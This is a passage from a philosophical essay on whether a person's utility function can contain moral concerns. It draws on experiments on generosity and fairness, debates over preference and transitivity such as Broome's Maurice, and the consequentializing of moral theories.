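A realist who wants to show that utilities are more than a record can look for signs of them outside the preferences she used to calculate them. Meacham and Weisberg give an example about belief. People hardly need to think before betting on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would take longer to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The time they take is evidence of how far apart their degrees of belief are. Similarly, if Dana hesitated longer over options whose utilities were close together, this would suggest that the gaps between her utilities correspond to something in her mind. Her reports of how much she minds breaking a promise, or how guilty she feels afterwards, would also suggest this, although many things besides desire affect guilt and hesitation.

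Prediction is another kind of evidence. If a function fitted to a person's choices in one setting correctly predicts her choices in a very different one, something about her has probably stayed the same. Economists have tried this with utility functions that include moral concerns.

They began to do so partly because of the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about her own money would accept any positive offer, but many people turn down small ones. The economist Colin Camerer, whom Wirt (2026) quotes, concluded in 2003 that the data falsify, as clearly as experimental data can, the assumption that players maximise their own payoffs. Many economists kept the assumption that people maximise something, and added terms to the utility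 function for fairness or other people's payoffs.

### Is generosity consistent?

Before we fit such a function to a generous person's choices, we might ask whether they are consistent enough for any function to fit. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested this with 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens between herself and an anonymous classmate, eight times for most students and eleven for one group. The number of tokens ranged from 40 to 100, and a token could be worth more to the giver or to the recipient. In one decision, for example, each of 60 tokens was worth 1 point if the student kept it and 2 points if she passed it on. In another, the values were reversed. Andreoni and Miller then picked one decision at random and paid both students ten cents per point.

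GARP is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Suppose a student chose division A when she could have afforded B. This reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. GARP forbids her to choose B on another occasion when she could have had A with something left over, and it also forbids longer cycles of the same kind. A student who breaks it might behave like this:

- When tokens are worth 2 to her and 1 to her classmate, she keeps 10 of the 60 and passes 50, so she gets 20 points and her classmate gets 50.
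- When tokens are worth 1 to her and 2 to her classmate, she keeps 50 and passes 10, so she gets 50 points and her classmate gets 20.

In each case she could have reached the other division with 45 tokens and had 15 left over. No utility function that increases with each person's points can fit both choices.

Only 18 of the 176 students broke GARP or one of two related axioms. For 14 of them, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation, and Andreoni and Miller counted only three students' violations as serious. They therefore reported that over 98% of students made choices consistent with maximising a utility function. The test wasn't too easy to pass, because in a simulation of 50,000 people choosing at random, 78% violated the axioms over eight decisions and about 95% over eleven.

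Many of the students also fitted one of three very simple functions of their own payoff, x, and their classmate's, y. Forty students kept everything, as if they maximised x. Twenty-five always made the two payoffs equal, as if they maximised the smaller of x and y. Another 11 gave the tokens to whichever person they were worth more to, as if they maximised x + y. Andreoni and Miller grouped the remaining students by the closest of these three patterns and estimated a more flexible function for each group.

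Andreoni and Miller used their results to predict behavior in other experiments. Their functions implied that 6% to 22% of choices in an earlier prisoner's dilemma study would be cooperative, and 20% were. Their predictions also came close to the average amounts people gave in several experiments where one person divides money with another. But they left out two well-known studies in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. People in those studies gave 9% and 15% on average, against about 23% in Andreoni and Miller's own experiment when a token was worth the same to both people. They say that this procedure seems to change the situation significantly, and that future work should account for such features of a game. So the function that fits a person's choices very well when the experimenter can see them may differ from the one that fits when he can't.

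### From one game to another

Andreoni and Miller predicted how groups would behave on average, but did not follow the same student from one kind of game to another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) did so in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, with 72 students at Royal Holloway, none of them economists. Each student played each of four games once, learned no results until the end, and was paid for one game chosen at random. Eleven students gave answers that didn't yield exact values for the function, so the main analysis covers 61.

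The function was one that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, her utility is

U = x − α(y − x) if she is behind or level,

U = x − β(x − y) if she is ahead.

The number α measures how much she minds being behind, which Blanco and her co-authors call envy, and β measures how much she minds being ahead, which they call guilt. They calculated α from the ultimatum game, in which each student stated which offers she would accept out of £20. Suppose she would take £5 but not £4. They treat her as indifferent between accepting and rejecting £4.50. Then 4.5 − α(15.5 − 4.5) = 0, so α is about 0.41. To find β, they asked whether she preferred £20 for herself and nothing for the other player, or an equal amount for each. If she keeps the £20 when the alternative is £10 each but gives it up for £11 each, they treat her as indifferent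 at £10.50 each. Then 20 − 20β = 10.5, so β is 0.475.

The researchers used these two numbers to predict each student's other decisions. In one game, each of two players had £10 and could put some of it into a common pot that paid each of them 70p for every £1 in it. A player who is ahead and contributes £1 loses 30p, while the other player gains 70p, so her lead shrinks by £1. This is worth it to her only if her β is above 0.3. Students with a lower β should contribute nothing, whatever they expect the other player to do. Of the 61 students, 20 had a β this low and 17 contributed nothing, so the prediction was close for the group as a whole. It was much less accurate for individuals, since only 7 of those 20 students contributed nothing, along with 10 of the other 41.

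| Decision | Who should make it, according to the function | Predicted number | Actual number | Share of predicted students who made it | Share of other students who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the pot | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate first in a prisoner's dilemma | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
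| Defect after the other player cooperates | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

In the first two decisions, the function allows other students to make the same choice if they have the right expectations, and the prediction about cooperating first depends on players knowing how guilt is distributed among the others. The group totals for the first three decisions don't differ significantly from the predictions, but a student's own α or β is almost no help in predicting what she did. In the last decision, the total is far from the prediction, but β does help to predict who defected, with a difference of borderline statistical significance.

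The students weren't choosing at random, since those who returned cooperation also made larger offers in the ultimatum game and put more into the pot. Twenty of the 61 followed a recognisable pattern throughout, with nine being fair and cooperative in every game and eleven in none. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different games bring out different motives, such as a dislike of inequality in one and a wish to repay kindness in another, and that the same two numbers happen to cover several of these motives on average. To account for all their results, they say, we would need to give each person one β for dividing money and another for returning favours. That may be true, but unless we tested whether the two βs predict choices in new games, we would only be recording these results in more detail.

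Woodward (2008), in *Social Preferences in Experimental Economics*, asks whether one-shot games like these can show that people have social preferences that explain their cooperation in everyday life. Even within the Royal Holloway sessions, which lasted about 50 minutes, most predictions about individuals did not hold from one part to the next. This suggests that we should be careful about using Dana's answers on promises and strangers to predict how she would treat a colleague or a cousin.

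### How the other person's payoff got into the function

The economists Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson think that functions like Fehr and Schmidt's were the wrong response to experiments in which people returned favours at their own expense. They complain that economists simply postulated that utility also depends on other people's payoffs, and kept all their other assumptions. In their book *Humanomics*, which Remic (2020) reviews, they ask why the other person's payoff appears in one's own utility function, and "How did it get there?" Wirt reports their view that the new theories were explanations without any social theory to support them.

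If the only evidence for a taste for fairness is that someone rejected an unfair offer, explaining the rejection by that taste is no better than saying opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Wilson (2010), in *Social Preferences Aren't Preferences*, describes this kind of explanation as forcing ordinary human behaviour to fit economists' models. Smith (2018) adds that if we assume people do everything for its utility, we can't distinguish what prompted an action from what it led to. For instance, someone might return a favour because she is grateful, not because she wants the other person to have more money. Smith and Wilson prefer Adam Smith's 1759 account of conduct. They also point to experiments in which changing people's intentions or the context affected choices more than changing the payoffs did, which is hard to explain with a function of payoffs alone.

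Defenders of these functions can partly answer the charge that social preferences merely restate behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt say that α and β can stand for a concern with people's intentions as well as a dislike of inequality. Economists can also fit Fehr and Schmidt's function to someone's answers in the ultimatum game and use it to predict whether she will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A mere restatement of her answers couldn't make false predictions about another game, and Blanco and her colleagues found that the function made many. So the charge is too strong against a function tested this way, though it is fair against one that economists adjust after every experiment.

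Smith and Wilson's question would remain even if the function had predicted every student perfectly. A β of 0.475 measures how much money someone will give up to avoid being ahead, but we can't infer from it whether she feels guilty, follows a rule her parents taught her, or has reached a conclusion by thinking about justice.

### Could any evidence count against utility?

Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The claim that people maximise their own monetary payoffs is testable, and experiments have refuted it. But he argues that the claim that they maximise utility can't be refuted, because nobody can observe utility. If someone takes $10 for certain over a 2% chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average, we can say she dislikes risk. Apparently inconsistent choices don't refute the claim either. If a man prefers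 steak to fish on Monday and fish to steak on Thursday, we can say he may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. If he ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, we can say the two Zs were slightly different, since no two occasions are exactly alike.

Thoma's flatmate made the same move when he distinguished tea on a day with a meeting from tea on a day without one. This was sensible because Thoma really did care about the meeting. But if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can remove any inconsistency.

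The economist Herbert Gintis, whose view Hodgson discusses, accepts that people often fail to maximise money, but argues that utility maximisation should still be a central tool for studying behaviour. His reason is that it requires only that people be consistent, and evolution has given us drives that make us respond to similar cues in regular ways. Hodgson answers that we can never show that someone is inconsistent without ruling out every change in the circumstances. He doesn't think this makes the theory meaningless, false or useless, and he notes that science may need some claims that nobody can falsify. His main complaint is that a theory that can explain anything explains very little in any particular case. Economists need further assumptions to get a definite prediction from it.

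The experiments on giving support both sides of this argument. Andreoni and Miller assumed that a student's utility depended only on how much money she and her classmate received, and three of their students clearly failed the test. We could explain those students' choices by saying that their moods changed between decisions, but then we would have given up the function being tested. Andreoni says in his notes, *Preferences for Altruism*, that carefully designed experiments can always contradict most models of fairness. So particular utility functions can fail, and some have. But Hodgson is right that the predictions came from assumptions about what people care about, such as the size of the gap between two payoffs, because maximisation alone would have been compatible with any result.

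### Prediction and justification

Suppose a future experiment goes better, and measuring how much Dana cares about promises in one setting lets us predict what she does in twenty others, how long she hesitates, and how she feels afterwards. This would be good evidence for realism about her utilities. We could then reasonably say that she keeps her promises partly because of the state we measured, and the explanation would no longer be circular.

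The justificatory circle would remain, since an accurate account of what Dana values doesn't show that she is right to value it. In one of Andreoni and Miller's decisions, a student divides 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if she keeps it and 2 points to her classmate if she passes it. A student who maximises her own payoff, x, keeps all 60. One who maximises the smaller payoff keeps 40 and passes 20, so that each of them gets 40 points. One who maximises the total, x + y, passes all 60, and her classmate gets 120 points. Each function fits the students in its group almost perfectly. If a good fit justified a function's values, it would be right to keep all the tokens, right to give them all away, and right to split the points equally.

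## Value judgements that enter before the theorem applies

A representation theorem turns a person's preferences over a list of outcomes into numbers. Somebody has to supply both the preferences and the list, and either can contain value judgements. If Dana's preference for K over L is itself a judgement that keeping her promise is better, morality is in her utility function before any calculation. K and N count as separate outcomes on the list only if somebody thinks that keeping a promise makes a difference worth recording, since the stranger gets no help in either.

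### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways concern for others can affect what a person does. She acts from sympathy if hearing about torture makes her feel ill and she acts partly for that reason. She acts from commitment if hearing about it makes her feel no worse, but she thinks torture is wrong and is prepared to help stop it. Someone who acts from commitment may choose an option she expects to leave her worse off. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's view that a choice can be a compromise among many considerations, "of which personal welfare may be just one".

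Sen wanted to replace economists' single ranking of a person's options with a structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. For example, Dana might have one ranking based on what she would enjoy and another based on what she thinks is right. She might wish she always acted on the second, even when she acts on the first.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman keeps the single ranking and includes commitment in it. He defines preferences in economics as "total subjective comparative evaluations". They take in everything the person thinks relevant, depend on how she sees things, and rank one thing against another. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains why economists need something like this definition. They assume that people choose whatever they most prefer among the options they believe they have. If preferences left out Dana's sense of duty, she could prefer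 one thing and choose another. So if she has moral commitments and acts on them, the economists' own assumption implies that her utility function includes those commitments.

In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen argues that it can be rational for a person to consider other people's goals and not just pursue her own, even if her own goals are unselfish. Suppose Dana would rather meet her friend tomorrow, but goes today because today matters to the friend. We can say that, all things considered, she prefers to go today. This predicts what she does, but it doesn't distinguish having a goal from making room for someone else's. That is a good reason not to infer a person's aims from her utility function, though she can still have one.

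### Three things a preference could be

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood assumes that a rational choice maximises the expectation of some quantity, and asks which quantity. On what he calls the neo-Humean view, it is utility, understood as a measure of preference. He defends the neo-Aristotelian view that it is a kind of goodness.

He begins with a deliberately silly definition, in which "she prefers A to B" means that she expects more money from A than from B. These preferences automatically obey the main axioms, because amounts of money can't be ranked in a circle, but they are a bad guide to choice. Suppose a ticket pays $2 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the ticket's expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8, ...), so the expected value is infinite,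 and by this definition she should give everything she has for one ticket. The definition also makes utility pointless, since dollars already measure these preferences.

So the neo-Humean needs a notion of preference that isn't just the expectation of some other quantity. Wedgwood finds two in ordinary English, where preferring something can mean liking it more or choosing it. A man whose doctor has told him to avoid cream may like his coffee better with cream and still choose it black. Decision theorists sometimes use a third notion, on which a preference is a value judgement. James Joyce, for instance, describes preferences as a person's all-things-considered judgements about how desirable various wagers are.

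Wedgwood treats Hausman's total evaluations as value judgements under another name, because Hausman never explains how the two differ. Erik Angner also reads Hausman this way in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), but argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. That may be fine for predicting what people buy, but Wedgwood wants to know what makes a choice reasonable or foolish. If "preference" only means whatever makes a model predict well, a person who violates the axioms hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

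Equating Hausman's view with Joyce's is a little hasty. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* suggests that preferences "constitute or imply" judgements about what is better. If they only imply them, a preference could be a separate state that moves a person to act. But we would then want to know why this state should obey the axioms, and the obvious answer is that the judgement behind it should obey them too.

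### Likings and choices

Wedgwood first questions the axioms that require a person to rank every option. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers a lottery for every probability, so Dana would need infinitely many preferences, and a human mind probably can't hold that many. Joyce and others therefore require only that her actual preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent ranking. There may be many ways to extend them. If Dana could say only that the chance of success at which she'd break her promise was between 70% and 90%, K could have any utility in that range, and a formalist would have to describe her by a set of functions.

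Wedgwood's main argument is that likings don't have to obey the other axioms, such as transitivity and independence, because a liking is only a partial evaluation. You can like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, without being irrational. Someone might object that a preference is an overall liking, which takes everything into account. Wedgwood replies that an overall liking would have to come from reasoning, which makes it more like a choice or a judgement.

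The reply seems too strong. After an evening with the witty, callous man, you may find, without reasoning about it, that you enjoyed it on balance. But even if overall likings exist, they are the wrong input for a function that is supposed to contain Dana's ethics. She is tired of her friend and might well enjoy helping the stranger more.

The choice reading has a familiar difficulty with indifference. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), Broome says that defining "she prefers A to B" as "she would choose A over B" "will do for donkeys, but not for people". In the old story, a donkey halfway between two equally good bales of hay starves because it can't decide. A person would take one of the bales, but that wouldn't mean she preferred it. Wedgwood repairs the definition by dividing a choice into two steps. The person first decides which options are eligible, then picks one of them. She prefers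 A to B if she counts A as eligible and B as ineligible.

He thinks Broome's example of two careers defeats the choice reading. Someone can join the army or the church, and neither career is better than the other, so she counts both as eligible. Suppose she is then offered a third option, the same army career with $500 more in salary. The ordinary army career is no longer eligible, because the better-paid one is better, but the church still is. By the definition, she now prefers the church to the ordinary army career, though she didn't before, so no fixed utilities can fit both situations.

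This is less damaging than Wedgwood believes, because we could define preference by what she would do if only two options were available. We could then describe her with a set of utility functions, as Joyce's weaker requirement allows. All of them rank the better-paid army career above the ordinary one, but some rank the church above both and others rank it below both. We can call an option eligible if at least one function ranks it highest among the available options. If she can choose only between the ordinary army career and the church, both are eligible. If the better-paid army career is also available, it and the church are eligible, but the ordinary army career isn't. This is the pattern Wedgwood describes, and it occurs without any change in the options' utilities.

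The choice reading still lacks a reason why a person's choices should obey independence. If choosing is just forming an intention, it is hard to see what is wrong with intentions that violate the axiom. We could say that someone who violates it will pass up a better option for a worse one, but that relies on judgements about what is better.

### When preferences are judgements of value

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes a textbook in which the symbol ≿ is read as "at least as good as", and objects that economists are supposed to study preferences here, not goodness. But if preferences are judgements about which option is better, or imply such judgements, we can see why they should be transitive. Broome argues that transitivity belongs to the logic of comparatives. If B is better than C, anything better than B must be better than C too, much as with "taller".

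It takes some care to say which judgement the preference is. Wedgwood points out that it can't simply be the belief that A is probably better than B. Suppose Dana is 51% confident that K is better than L by 1 unit of goodness, and 49% confident that L is better than K by 100 units. She thinks K is probably better, but it would be reckless to act on that, because the expected difference is

0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 100 = −48.49.

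A rational person in her position would choose L. So the relevant attitude must be a higher *expectation* of goodness, which obeys the axioms. Expectations are numbers, so ranking options by them can't produce a cycle. If we mix the same third option into both sides in the same proportion, we add the same amount to each, so their order doesn't change and independence holds too.

But this definition has the same form as the silly one, with goodness in place of money. Dana's beliefs about how good the outcomes might be, and her confidence in each, already determine what she should choose. Wedgwood concludes that preference and utility are redundant. He finds the axioms plausible only on a reading that turns the theory into one about expected goodness.

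Redundancy is a fault for a neo-Humean who wanted to say what makes choices rational without mentioning goodness, but it needn't be for someone who uses utility to describe Dana. Broome (1991) argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that Humeans and their opponents should both accept that a rational person desires things to an extent equal to their expected goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. If he is right, Dana's answers about gambles can be evidence of what she believes about goodness, which she might find hard to state directly. A utility function based on those answers can therefore be useful even though her beliefs about goodness don't depend on it.

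Wedgwood's own theory also has a problem with the scale. He grants that a person may reasonably play safe with any kind of goodness we understand before we have a theory of rational choice. She may take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble's expected value is 100.5. So the quantity whose expectation she should maximise, which he calls choiceworthiness, must be "tailor-made" for the theory.

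If choiceworthiness is whatever a rational person maximises the expectation of, and a rational choice is whatever maximises expected choiceworthiness, the definitions are circular. Wedgwood uses the career case to learn from outside this circle that choiceworthiness is sometimes incomplete and depends on which options are available, and he says that much more work is needed. But he learns this by first judging which careers a person could reasonably choose, so the judgements come before the quantity, just as Dana's answers came before her utilities.

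On the value-judgement reading, a utility function can contain morality without any trick. The theorem applies equally to Dana's judgement that promises matter and to Ben's that they don't.

### Maurice's holiday

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational in itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. On this view, if a person prefers the result of one action to the result of another, and doesn't care about the actions themselves, she should prefer the first action. Her preferences should also meet consistency requirements such as transitivity. So a moderate Humean can allow the utility function to contain any morality, or none, as long as the person's preferences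 are coherent.

Broome tests this position with a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice prefers home, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. (Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured, not cowardly.) His preferences run in a circle:

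home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Maurice has reasons for each preference and doesn't seem irrational. An obvious way to defend him is to say that "home" is really two outcomes, since staying at home is cowardly in one case and not in the other:

home when offered Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home when offered mountaineering

The circle has gone. Unfortunately, as with Hodgson's two Zs, we can remove any circle by splitting one option according to what else is on offer, then putting one version at the top of the ranking and the other at the bottom. If all such splits are allowed, transitivity doesn't forbid any pattern of choices.

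The same move works on independence. In Allais's problem, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as a different outcome from simply getting nothing, because of the regret, we can assign utilities of 0 to nothing, 1 to $2,400, 1.04 to $2,500 and −1 to nothing-with-regret. Both common preferences then maximize expected utility. The sure $2,400 has a utility of 1, while the first gamble has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1.04 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.9932. In the second choice, there is no sure thing to regret turning down, so the riskier option has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1.04 = 0.3432, against 0.34 for the safer one.

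Regret is a real feeling, and perhaps people are right to take it into account. But the axioms don't limit how finely we can split outcomes to accommodate such feelings. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines Herb, who is choosing shares and wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. We can split "Fiat" in two, as we split "home", but Herb's preferences still seem circular.

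Broome's solution is to count outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but having Volkswagen on the list presumably isn't. He also gives another version of the rule, which lets us split outcomes as finely as we like but requires a person to be indifferent between any two unless a difference between them justifies a preference. Herb's preferences are circular under either version, because the first allows only one Fiat outcome, and the second allows two but requires him to be indifferent between them.

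Both forms of the rule forbid particular preferences, which is awkward for the moderate Humean. Herb is not allowed to prefer Fiat-without-Volkswagen to Fiat-with-Volkswagen, however well that preference fits with his others. If the moderate Humean accepts the rule, she admits that a preference can be irrational in itself and is no longer a Humean. If she rejects it, Broome argues, she has to allow any pattern of practical preferences and becomes an extreme Humean.

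People have long objected to Humeans by describing strange but consistent preferences, such as those of Derek Parfit's character who doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. A determined Humean can dismiss this objection by calling the character odd. Broome's argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns transitivity, a requirement that moderate Humeans accept.

### Can the Humean let people describe their own outcomes?

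James Dreier replies that transitivity still restricts Maurice's preferences after the split, though not his actual choices. If he prefers home-when-offered-Rome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he must prefer home-when-offered-Rome to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would no longer mean turning down only Rome. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask whether he would like it more than climbing. If he wouldn't, his preferences are intransitive.

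Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, answers with the example of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so in that case she would rather stay home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she may prefer skiing to staying at home however the options are described, and so fail Dreier's test. Dreier could test the distinction that matters to her, between two ways of visiting Rome, but he would first need to know which distinction that is. Filipović adds that Herb can pass the test because he may sincerely prefer Fiat-when-offered-Renault to Volkswagen, but this doesn't make his preferences seem any better.

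Mamou's own, simpler defence of the moderate Humean is that when decision theorists apply the axioms, they assume the description of the problem already includes everything the person cares about. In a textbook problem where you win money if a red ball is drawn from an urn, for example, they assume you don't also care about the colour for its own sake. Maurice therefore can't switch between descriptions when it suits him. If he cares about cowardice, there are four outcomes and he is consistent, but if he doesn't, there are only three and he is inconsistent. Mamou thinks Broome expects decision theory to settle how a problem should be represented, which requires a separate theory.

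He illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option is described as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. To call them inconsistent, we have to assume that they care only about how many people live and die, and not about any possible difference between saving people and preventing their deaths.

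Filipović objects that Mamou's assumption doesn't deal with Herb's case. It matters to Herb whether Volkswagen is on offer, so a description that includes everything he cares about will contain two Fiats. In general, the same concerns that lead a person to rank an outcome in two places will lead her to count it as two outcomes, so she will hardly ever be inconsistent.

The Humean can still call Herb's preferences unreasonable if they rest on a false belief, as Hume himself allowed. Filipović describes Herb as wanting only a high return. If so, the presence of Volkswagen matters to him only if he thinks it affects what Fiat will pay, which is a mistake about shares. If Herb hates the pairing for its own sake, he wants something besides money, and his preferences are eccentric but coherent. So transitivity isn't completely empty on Mamou's view. We can use it to show that someone is irrational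 when we know their concerns from a source other than the circle itself. But the moderate Humean has to accept that it can never show this of someone who sincerely cares about the pairing.

Mamou also concedes that his argument doesn't rule out objections to Humeanism at the earlier stage, when we decide how to represent the problem, which is where Dana's ethics enters. On Mamou's view, K and N are different outcomes because the promise matters to her, whereas on Broome's they are different only if it is reasonable for the promise to matter. Broome's rule gives us a stronger theory, but anyone who then used Dana's function to show that promises matter would be arguing in a circle, because we already needed that judgement to write down the outcomes.

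### Which differences count?

Broome's rule, that a difference counts if it changes how good the outcome is, is also hard to apply. In Filipović's variation on Maurice's story, Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly watching it after turning down the real thing. Feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome only if it makes the outcome worse in the relevant way, and Filipović sees no way to settle that without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is reasonable. If silliness counts, we also need a reason to exclude Herb's hatred of the pairing. We seem to need a list of acceptable feelings, which would have to come from a theory of value.

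We can't avoid such a theory by looking at who loses money. The usual defence of transitivity is that people with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. But Maurice can lose money this way even after we have split his outcomes. He pays to swap mountaineering for Rome, then pays again to swap Rome for home. Then someone offers him mountaineering, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays to go climbing. Broome calls this unfair because the offer itself makes what Maurice has worse, as if someone stole his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader hasn't deceived Maurice or used any information he lacks. Whoever is right, the argument doesn't settle how to describe the outcomes. It shows that Maurice is exploitable if we count plane tickets and climbing trips, but we still have to decide whether those are the right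 things to count.

Filipović would rather not split the outcomes. He proposes describing them as things a person can choose or exchange regardless of what else is on offer, so staying home is the same outcome whatever the alternative. The description can still include an outcome's history, such as whether $100 was stolen or a gift. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, but Filipović accepts that they may still be rational, because transitivity holds only in some kinds of situation. Maurice could take the first holiday that seems good enough and never cycle through the options.

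This way of drawing up the list doesn't require a view about whether cowardice is bad. But it causes problems in ethics, where what a person should do often depends on what else she could have done. In an example of Sen's that Mamou retells, a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. She can be perfectly rational, but no utility function represents her preferences under Filipović's descriptions.

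## Which moral theories a utility function can express

The problem with Sen's polite guest may also arise for whole moral theories. Even for a theory that forbids lying, protects rights or lets people put their own children first, there may be a function that gives the highest number to exactly the acts the theory permits. If every possible theory has such a function, the claim that morality is a utility function rules out none of them.

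Moral philosophers usually ask this about consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. To consequentialize a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that, combined with this rule, yields the theory's verdicts about which acts are required, permitted or wrong.

### The Footian procedure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general recipe for producing such a ranking. Its name comes from Philippa Foot, who argued in 1985 that we have no idea of the best outcome that is independent of what justice permits. The recipe has three steps:

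1. Describe each outcome broadly, so that it includes the act itself as well as the act's effects.
2. List the available acts and note which of them the theory permits.
3. Rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one.

The broad description in step 1 is less strange than it may look. In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann retells Dreier's example of someone who practises her badminton serve. She may value the fitness it brings, but she may also value having practised, as part of a good life. Similarly, the outcome of breaking a promise can include the fact that the promise was broken.

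Suppose a theory forbids breaking promises, whatever the benefits. Dana can keep her promise (K), or break it and spare the stranger a painful night (H). The theory permits only keeping it, so K gets 1 and H gets 0, although Dana's own function ranked H above K. If she picks the outcome with the higher number, she does what the theory requires, whether or not the number explains why she should.

The recipe works for any single choice if the theory permits at least one of the options, but the result is as uninformative as Kennaway's 1s and 0s. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, calls this type of result "as true as it is irrelevant". The claim about morality can rule anything out only if the same numbers must apply to several choices or several people.

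The recipe also works in reverse. As Baumann explains, we could write down every verdict of utilitarianism as a commandment. This challenges the idea, which Martin Peterson (2008) discusses in *The Asymmetry Argument*, that consequentialists can account for duties and rights, while believers in duties and rights can't account for the importance of consequences, so that it is almost impossible not to be a consequentialist. Baumann admits that such a list of commandments would hardly look like a moral theory, but a ranking made only by copying verdicts doesn't look much better.

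### Abe, Bert and Carl

Suppose that Bert and Carl will break their promises if Abe keeps his, and will keep them if Abe breaks his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common sense holds that Abe should still keep his promise. A function that subtracts 1 for each broken promise gives the wrong answer, because it assigns −2 if Abe keeps his promise and −1 if he breaks it.

Giving Abe's promise more weight doesn't fix this. Suppose we subtract 3 if Abe breaks his promise and 1 for each promise broken by anyone else. Abe's keeping his promise then scores −2 and his breaking it scores −3, so the function correctly ranks keeping it higher. But suppose Bert can keep his own promise only if Abe ends up breaking his. The same function gives −3 if Bert keeps his promise and −1 if he breaks it, so it requires Bert to break it, which the rule also forbids. To get both cases right,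 a single function would have to weight Abe's promise above Bert's and Bert's above Abe's, which is impossible.

The usual solution is to give each person a separate function, in which that person's own promises count for 3 and everyone else's for 1. There are reasons to do this besides getting the right verdicts. Many people think we have a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and Dreier points out that it seems fitting for each parent to prefer the safety of their own children. But a weight of 3 would be too low if Abe could prevent four other people from breaking their promises by breaking his own, because −4 is lower than −3. If the rule has no exceptions, his own promise has to outweigh any number of other people's.

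This is a problem for someone who thinks morality is a single quantity everyone should maximise. If Abe and Bert both follow the rule, they aim at different outcomes, and one may have to stop the other from achieving his. It isn't a problem for someone who only wants to describe Dana, since her utility function was always specific to her.

Abe's function may also have to change from one moment to the next. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes an agent with an absolute rule against lying, whose function at time t1 puts infinite weight on not lying at t1. At t2 the agent needs a new function that puts infinite weight on not lying at t2. If the first function had also put infinite weight on not lying at t2, it could have permitted a lie at t1 to prevent one at t2, which the rule forbids. Likewise, Abe is not allowed to break one promise today to avoid breaking two next month.

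Another commenter replied that the old weights can stay in place, since nobody can change the past. This suggests that Abe could keep one function for life by giving each promise more weight than all the later ones combined. If he makes three promises, he could give them weights of 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the first loses 4, while breaking both of the others loses only 3, so he keeps the first. Once the first is settled, he keeps the second, because breaking it loses more than breaking the third. Every verdict is right, but only because the first promise counts as four times as important as the last, which Abe doesn't believe.

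### Brown's three conditions

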